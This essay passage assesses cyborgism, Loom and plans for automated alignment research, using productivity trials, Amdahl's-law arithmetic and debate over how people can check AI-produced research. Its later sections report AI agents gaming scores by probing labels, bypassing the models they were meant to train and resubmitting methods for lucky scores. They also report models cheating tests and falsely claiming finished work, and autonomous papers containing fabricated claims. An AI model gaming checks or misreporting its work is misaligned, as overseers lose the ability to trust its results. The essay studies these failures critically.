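janus argued that cyborgs make the best human overseers of AI, because long practice gives them an accurate picture of how a model behaves and lets them notice when it does something unexpected. janus's early understanding of chain-of-thought prompting supports this. But janus also describes being almost convinced, at various points, that the company behind AI Dungeon had switched to a more powerful model or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true. The writing had improved around the time janus began using an interface that showed up to a dozen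 continuations at once. So a very experienced user noticed a real change and nearly put it down to the wrong cause.

Programmers have made a similar mistake about their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, according to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI.

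The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it.

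The misjudgement is the more useful result here, and METR (2025) also considered it the more robust one. Experts working on code they knew well misjudged something that a clock can measure. A researcher trying to decide whether Loom has improved her thinking about alignment has no comparable measure. This gives some reason to discount impressions that it has, including janus's account of the indirect benefits. It doesn't show that the benefits are unreal, and it provides little evidence about whether anyone's beliefs have shifted.

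Requarth argues that an expert may be good at noticing that a particular suggestion is wrong but poor at noticing that her whole sense of the problem has shifted. She can reject everything a model offers and still come away thinking about different questions. He cites a study in which a listing price manipulated by researchers swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted its influence, but the agents mostly did not. In another study he cites, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how they had done.

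That last result raises doubts about a proposal that relies on knowing the model well, although knowing about AI in general is different from spending months steering one model. Requarth points out that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing, though he allows that scientists may resist influence better than most people. A trial for cyborgs would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could write down their views on several open questions, use Loom on a randomly chosen half of the questions, and then record their views again. Colleagues who don't know which questions involved Loom could compare the answers. The trial would show whether Loom changes researchers' views, but not whether the new views are more accurate.

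### Immersion, lost sleep and distress

A person can also be harmed without believing anything false. Flipnash, a LessWrong user who had explored branching text in a similar way, warned that the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text can disappear, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. What the characters say can then hurt the user, and they may say anything to which the model gives a non-zero probability. Flipnash also warned about losing sleep, especially for people who feel the weight of the world on their shoulders, and about models that continue a despairing line of thought once it has started. Flipnash advised users to sleep and to steer the text towards solutions. A model could probably reinforce a delusion in the same way, since it will also continue a text whose premises are delusional.

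Another commenter did not mind the missing barrier, and said they had never felt more like themselves than when mixing their thoughts with an AI's. janus had also experienced this loss of the boundary and designed interfaces to bring it about, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. This is hard to reconcile with a suggestion from the discussion of Krueger's objection, where a commenter wanted a clean, well-understood interface between person and AI. A researcher who no longer feels where her own thoughts end will find it harder to tell whether she or the AI is directing the work.

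janus replied that Loom itself offers some protection. Someone who sees many continuations side by side can see that each is arbitrary, one of an endless number the model could have produced, and this breaks part of the spell. janus thought a chat window was worse, because it looks like a conversation with a single stable person and invites attachment. janus reported hundreds of hours with language models and no apparent psychological harm, but still felt the effect of passages that seemed true.

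I find the reply convincing about attachment to a character but less so about beliefs. When eight continuations disagree, the reader can see that none of them is authoritative. But if all eight share an assumption, the reader may take their agreement as confirmation, even though they all come from the same model and prompt.

janus also thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs, and that simulators can be addictive for anyone trying to escape the real world. The agenda would have to rely on people who care more about solving alignment than about escape. janus expected most of them to stay on track, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun and keeps reminding them why the problem matters. But people who care that much about alignment are also likely to feel the weight of the world on their shoulders, which is the state in which Flipnash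 thought sleep was easiest to lose.

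## How much each approach could speed up alignment research, and who checks the results

A tool that leaves the researcher in charge saves her time only on the parts of her work that it touches. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, shows how much this matters. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the work that the tool doesn't speed up, and p/s is the time the rest takes with the tool. The overall speedup S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however fast the tool gets. A tool that speeds up half of a researcher's work can make her at most twice as fast, and one that speeds up 90 percent of it can make her at most ten times as fast.

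### What a cyborg could gain

Most forecasts in the debate were modest. One commenter guessed that the gain would be under 50 percent. A tool that triples a researcher's speed on half of her work makes her 50 percent faster overall. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought in early 2023 that AI tools could plausibly double the pace of research, and that a five- to tenfold gain was the optimistic end. By Amdahl's law, a tool must speed up at least 80 percent of the work to make research five times faster overall.

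Wentworth was counting only the steps that hold up research on the hard problems of alignment. He thought writing or coding would be easier to speed up by that much. He expected a ceiling because tools inherently leave most of the important thinking to their users. He pointed out that Google search is very useful but did not make research 100 times faster.

Another commenter could not name any product that had tripled anyone's research output. The commenter proposed a test for people who believe they have one, which is to ask whether they would rather work nine hours a day without the tool or three hours with it.

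Loom probably doesn't save much writing time. If a user reads eight 75-word continuations at 240 words a minute and keeps one, she gets 75 words in two and a half minutes. That is 30 words a minute, roughly the speed of typing. She can discard nonsense at a glance, so the real rate is somewhat higher, but most of the benefit has to come from better ideas.

### Tools for the wrong bottleneck

Wentworth's larger objection was that most of the people building the tools had almost no experience with the hard problems of alignment, and that many had turned to tools to avoid those problems. He compared them to the founders of a start-up that makes products for laboratory biologists. He guessed that if none of the founders has done much laboratory work, the chance of a really useful product falls about tenfold, even if they study their users carefully. Such founders are likely to speed up something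 that wasn't holding anyone back.

In his own work, coding an experiment took hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months. If the coding takes two days and working out what to test takes twenty, a tool that writes the code instantly shortens the project from 22 days to 20, making it 1.1 times as fast.

Wentworth also thought that random ideas were what alignment research lacked least, an objection that applies directly to Loom. When commenters defended generated text as a way out of a mental rut, he replied that nearly all random ideas violate the known constraints on a solution. A researcher has to understand those constraints before she can pick out the few ideas worth having.

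Wentworth advised toolmakers to do alignment research first, then build for one person or a handful and learn quickly from the results. Jacques Thibodeau, who was building such tools, mostly agreed. He had spent six months on research at MATS for this reason and doubted that was long enough. He planned to keep doing both research and tool-building, so that his own bottlenecks would show him what to build. He was aiming for a speed-up of ten times or more, or at least for particular breakthroughs, and had not decided when to give up. Another commenter found Wentworth's penalty for inexperience too harsh and put it at 30 to 80 percent.

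The objection applies less to Loom than to most tools, because janus built it for janus's own work. janus said GPT-3 helped little with alignment directly because the model was too weak, but if Wentworth is right, a shortage of text may never have been the problem.

### A thousand years of work a week

Superalignment aimed for a much larger speedup. Leike said in a podcast interview that automated researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Stephen McAleese, who assessed the plan on LessWrong, calculated that even one thousand years of work per week would require research to go 52,000 times faster, because a thousand years contain about 52,000 weeks. Even if the machines did their share instantly, people could do only 1/52,000 of the work, leaving about 99.998 percent to the machines.

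McAleese also considered a more realistic case in which AI writes whole papers and people check them. If a person needs 100 hours to write a paper and one hour to check it, an AI that writes papers instantly would make research 100 times faster. If checking takes ten hours, research would be ten times faster, which is the speed-up Thibodeau wanted from a tool.

A 52,000-fold speedup would produce a thousand years of work in a week, or roughly 20,000 papers. One full-time reviewer with a week to read them would have about seven seconds for each. If 100 reviewers split the papers, they would have about 12 minutes for each, which still isn't enough.

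Human judgement therefore limits how fast both plans can go. People using Loom judge the text paragraph by paragraph, and under Superalignment they review the final results. A faster model would not speed up either kind of checking. OpenAI planned to give its reviewers AI help, which could save a great deal of time if people have good reason to trust it.

McAleese doubted that systems well short of human level would do much more than double researchers' productivity. If he was right, a cautious version of OpenAI's plan would have sped up alignment research about as much as Wentworth thought tools plausibly could.

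### Whether the larger speed-up is worth the danger

The curator who featured *Cyborgism* on LessWrong liked that it did not hide the hard part of the problem. Cyborgism still requires a human to work on that part, which a plan for an automated researcher can leave to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the launch of Superalignment, the LessWrong user orthonormal argued that an automated alignment researcher would need to reason about deception, people's blind spots and ways to hide thoughts from interpretability tools. The commenter thought it unwise to train a goal-directed AI to think about these things, even if its developers want it to treat them as faults to prevent. An AI that knows only some branch of engineering seemed safer to orthonormal.

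A commenter replied that only a vastly superhuman system could do the engineering that orthonormal had in mind, which would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The commenter thought a human-level system might be enough to overtake all existing alignment research, and that its lower intelligence mattered more than which subjects it knew about.

Another commenter preferred something like Cyborgism because its models would do no dangerous planning. The reply was that the plan would eventually need to make researchers 10 to 100 times faster, not just 1.5 to 4 times, and that this probably means letting AI work alone for long stretches. The choice between the plans depends heavily on that estimate. If a fourfold speed-up is enough, cyborgs might achieve it without dangerous planning, but if alignment needs a hundredfold speed-up, people can do at most 1 percent of the work,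 and the human in a cyborg does far more than that.

Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, proposed an approach between cyborgism and automated alignment research. Its "cognitive emulations" would be AI systems that reason in a human-like way and have abilities capped near the human level, so that people could understand and correct them more easily. Unlike a simulator in Loom, they could do alignment research themselves.

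One commenter objected to both Conjecture's approach and Superalignment, arguing that anyone who needs a single human-level researcher can hire a person, so the benefit comes from running many copies at high speed. The commenter said somebody then has to explain why the whole system is safe, because safe individual copies don't guarantee a safe system. McAleese was less worried because he thought extra copies get more work done without making the system much more capable.

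### The ignorant client

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot make her see that this is impossible. Wentworth expected people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position.

He gives the example of someone who asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Interpretability tools show that the model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The user's boss hears that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Nobody notices the mistake, so trial and error cannot correct it.

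A reviewer of the post replied that people can often check an idea they could not have invented, because otherwise someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. Another commenter pointed out that research by people alone has the same problem, since people who can't recognise a good solution will not recognise their own.

These replies show that the argument alone doesn't favour human research. They don't refute Wentworth's advice that would-be clients should become experts, which he gave because even partial knowledge lets them catch more errors. One story from the comments shows why partial knowledge matters. A man in the septic business hired someone to write a simple app for tracking his customers. He could see that it was slow and buggy, but he couldn't have told in advance which developers were competent.

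Checking also gets harder when an AI has learned to satisfy the checker. In a discussion of Leike's plan, one commenter supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. One of these texts picked at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the most promising-looking ones would not improve the odds.

The numbers are invented, and researchers don't pick texts at random. Another participant objected that a similar tally would also count against proposals written by people. The reply was that people know something about how they arrived at their proposals and can share it, while an AI's account of its reasoning may be easier to fake. Leike conceded that people will eventually find it very hard to tell sound proposals from ones that only look sound, but he was fairly optimistic that they could still do it with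 AI assistance.

### What people can check

How well people can check research depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts it by how people judge it. Some tasks can be judged by a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most empirical science takes more interpretation, but further experiments can expose a mistaken interpretation. Experiments and proofs can't settle conceptual research, such as working out how AI might cause a disaster or whether the evidence shows that a system is safe. People can only think and argue about such questions, and their record in comparable fields, such as philosophy, is weak.

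Carlsmith is hopeful about automating empirical alignment research, because it resembles physics or biology, where people have judged one another's work fairly well. Developers could then use a lot of it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher as good as the best humans without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is wrong about that, people may need the AI's help with the research they are least able to check.

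He adds that people judge a colleague's work partly by how it came about. They usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right, but may lack such evidence about an AI. A cyborg has some advantage because the researcher saw the argument develop. However, people are poor at noticing how a tool has changed their own work.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that checking tends to miss the error when an AI wrongly reports that a paper is missing nothing important. A researcher can usually confirm an AI's report that a paper lacks an important idea, but she can't confirm a report that nothing is missing.

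*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce convincing but false evidence that the next model is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for, such as naming the file for a test of hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

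Combining many results is another weak point. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on a single theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions.

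People make these mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments correct them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because someone may deploy a dangerous model before the correction comes. They give good reasons to expect that an AI's errors will be harder for reviewers to spot, but they don't measure how much harder. The faults they report in current models are easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

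### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Anthropic has run two experiments with automated alignment researchers. Both used problems that a computer can score, the kind that Carlsmith considered easiest to evaluate.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovers. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent scores 0.5.

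Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. The team tried two of them on new data, and one worked on both mathematics and code while the other worked only on mathematics. One of the best methods produced no significant improvement when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems.

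The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. They changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. On the coding problems, they bypassed both models by running the code to see whether it worked. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so the 0.97 result may be somewhat inflated.

Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This directly supports the reply to Wentworth that checking can be easier than doing, at least on a problem where researchers can use a score for much of the checking. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results.

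In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to train small models out of ten known faults. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Several benchmarks measured each fault, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

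Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each of these, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

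They also found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. This counts against having people supply the ideas and machines carry them out, at least where an agent can easily try hundreds of its own ideas. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but the score covers only the same ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no score to improve when a fault lacks a benchmark.

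Someone therefore has to decide what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) leaves human researchers to do this and to interpret surprising results, and hopes that automating the scorable tasks will give them more time for such work. Agents seem to need more help with it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in generating ideas.

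Evidence from AI research in general is similar. Fortune (2026) reports that humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted papers.

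The Anthropic experiments don't show how much of alignment research a computer can score. That share matters because, by Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't speed up limits the overall speedup. If choosing what to measure and judging what the results mean take up 30 percent of the work, agents that did everything else instantly would make the research about 3.3 times faster, which is less than Wentworth's optimistic forecast for tools. To reach Leike's figure of a thousand years of research a week, agents would also have to take over nearly all of that 30 percent.
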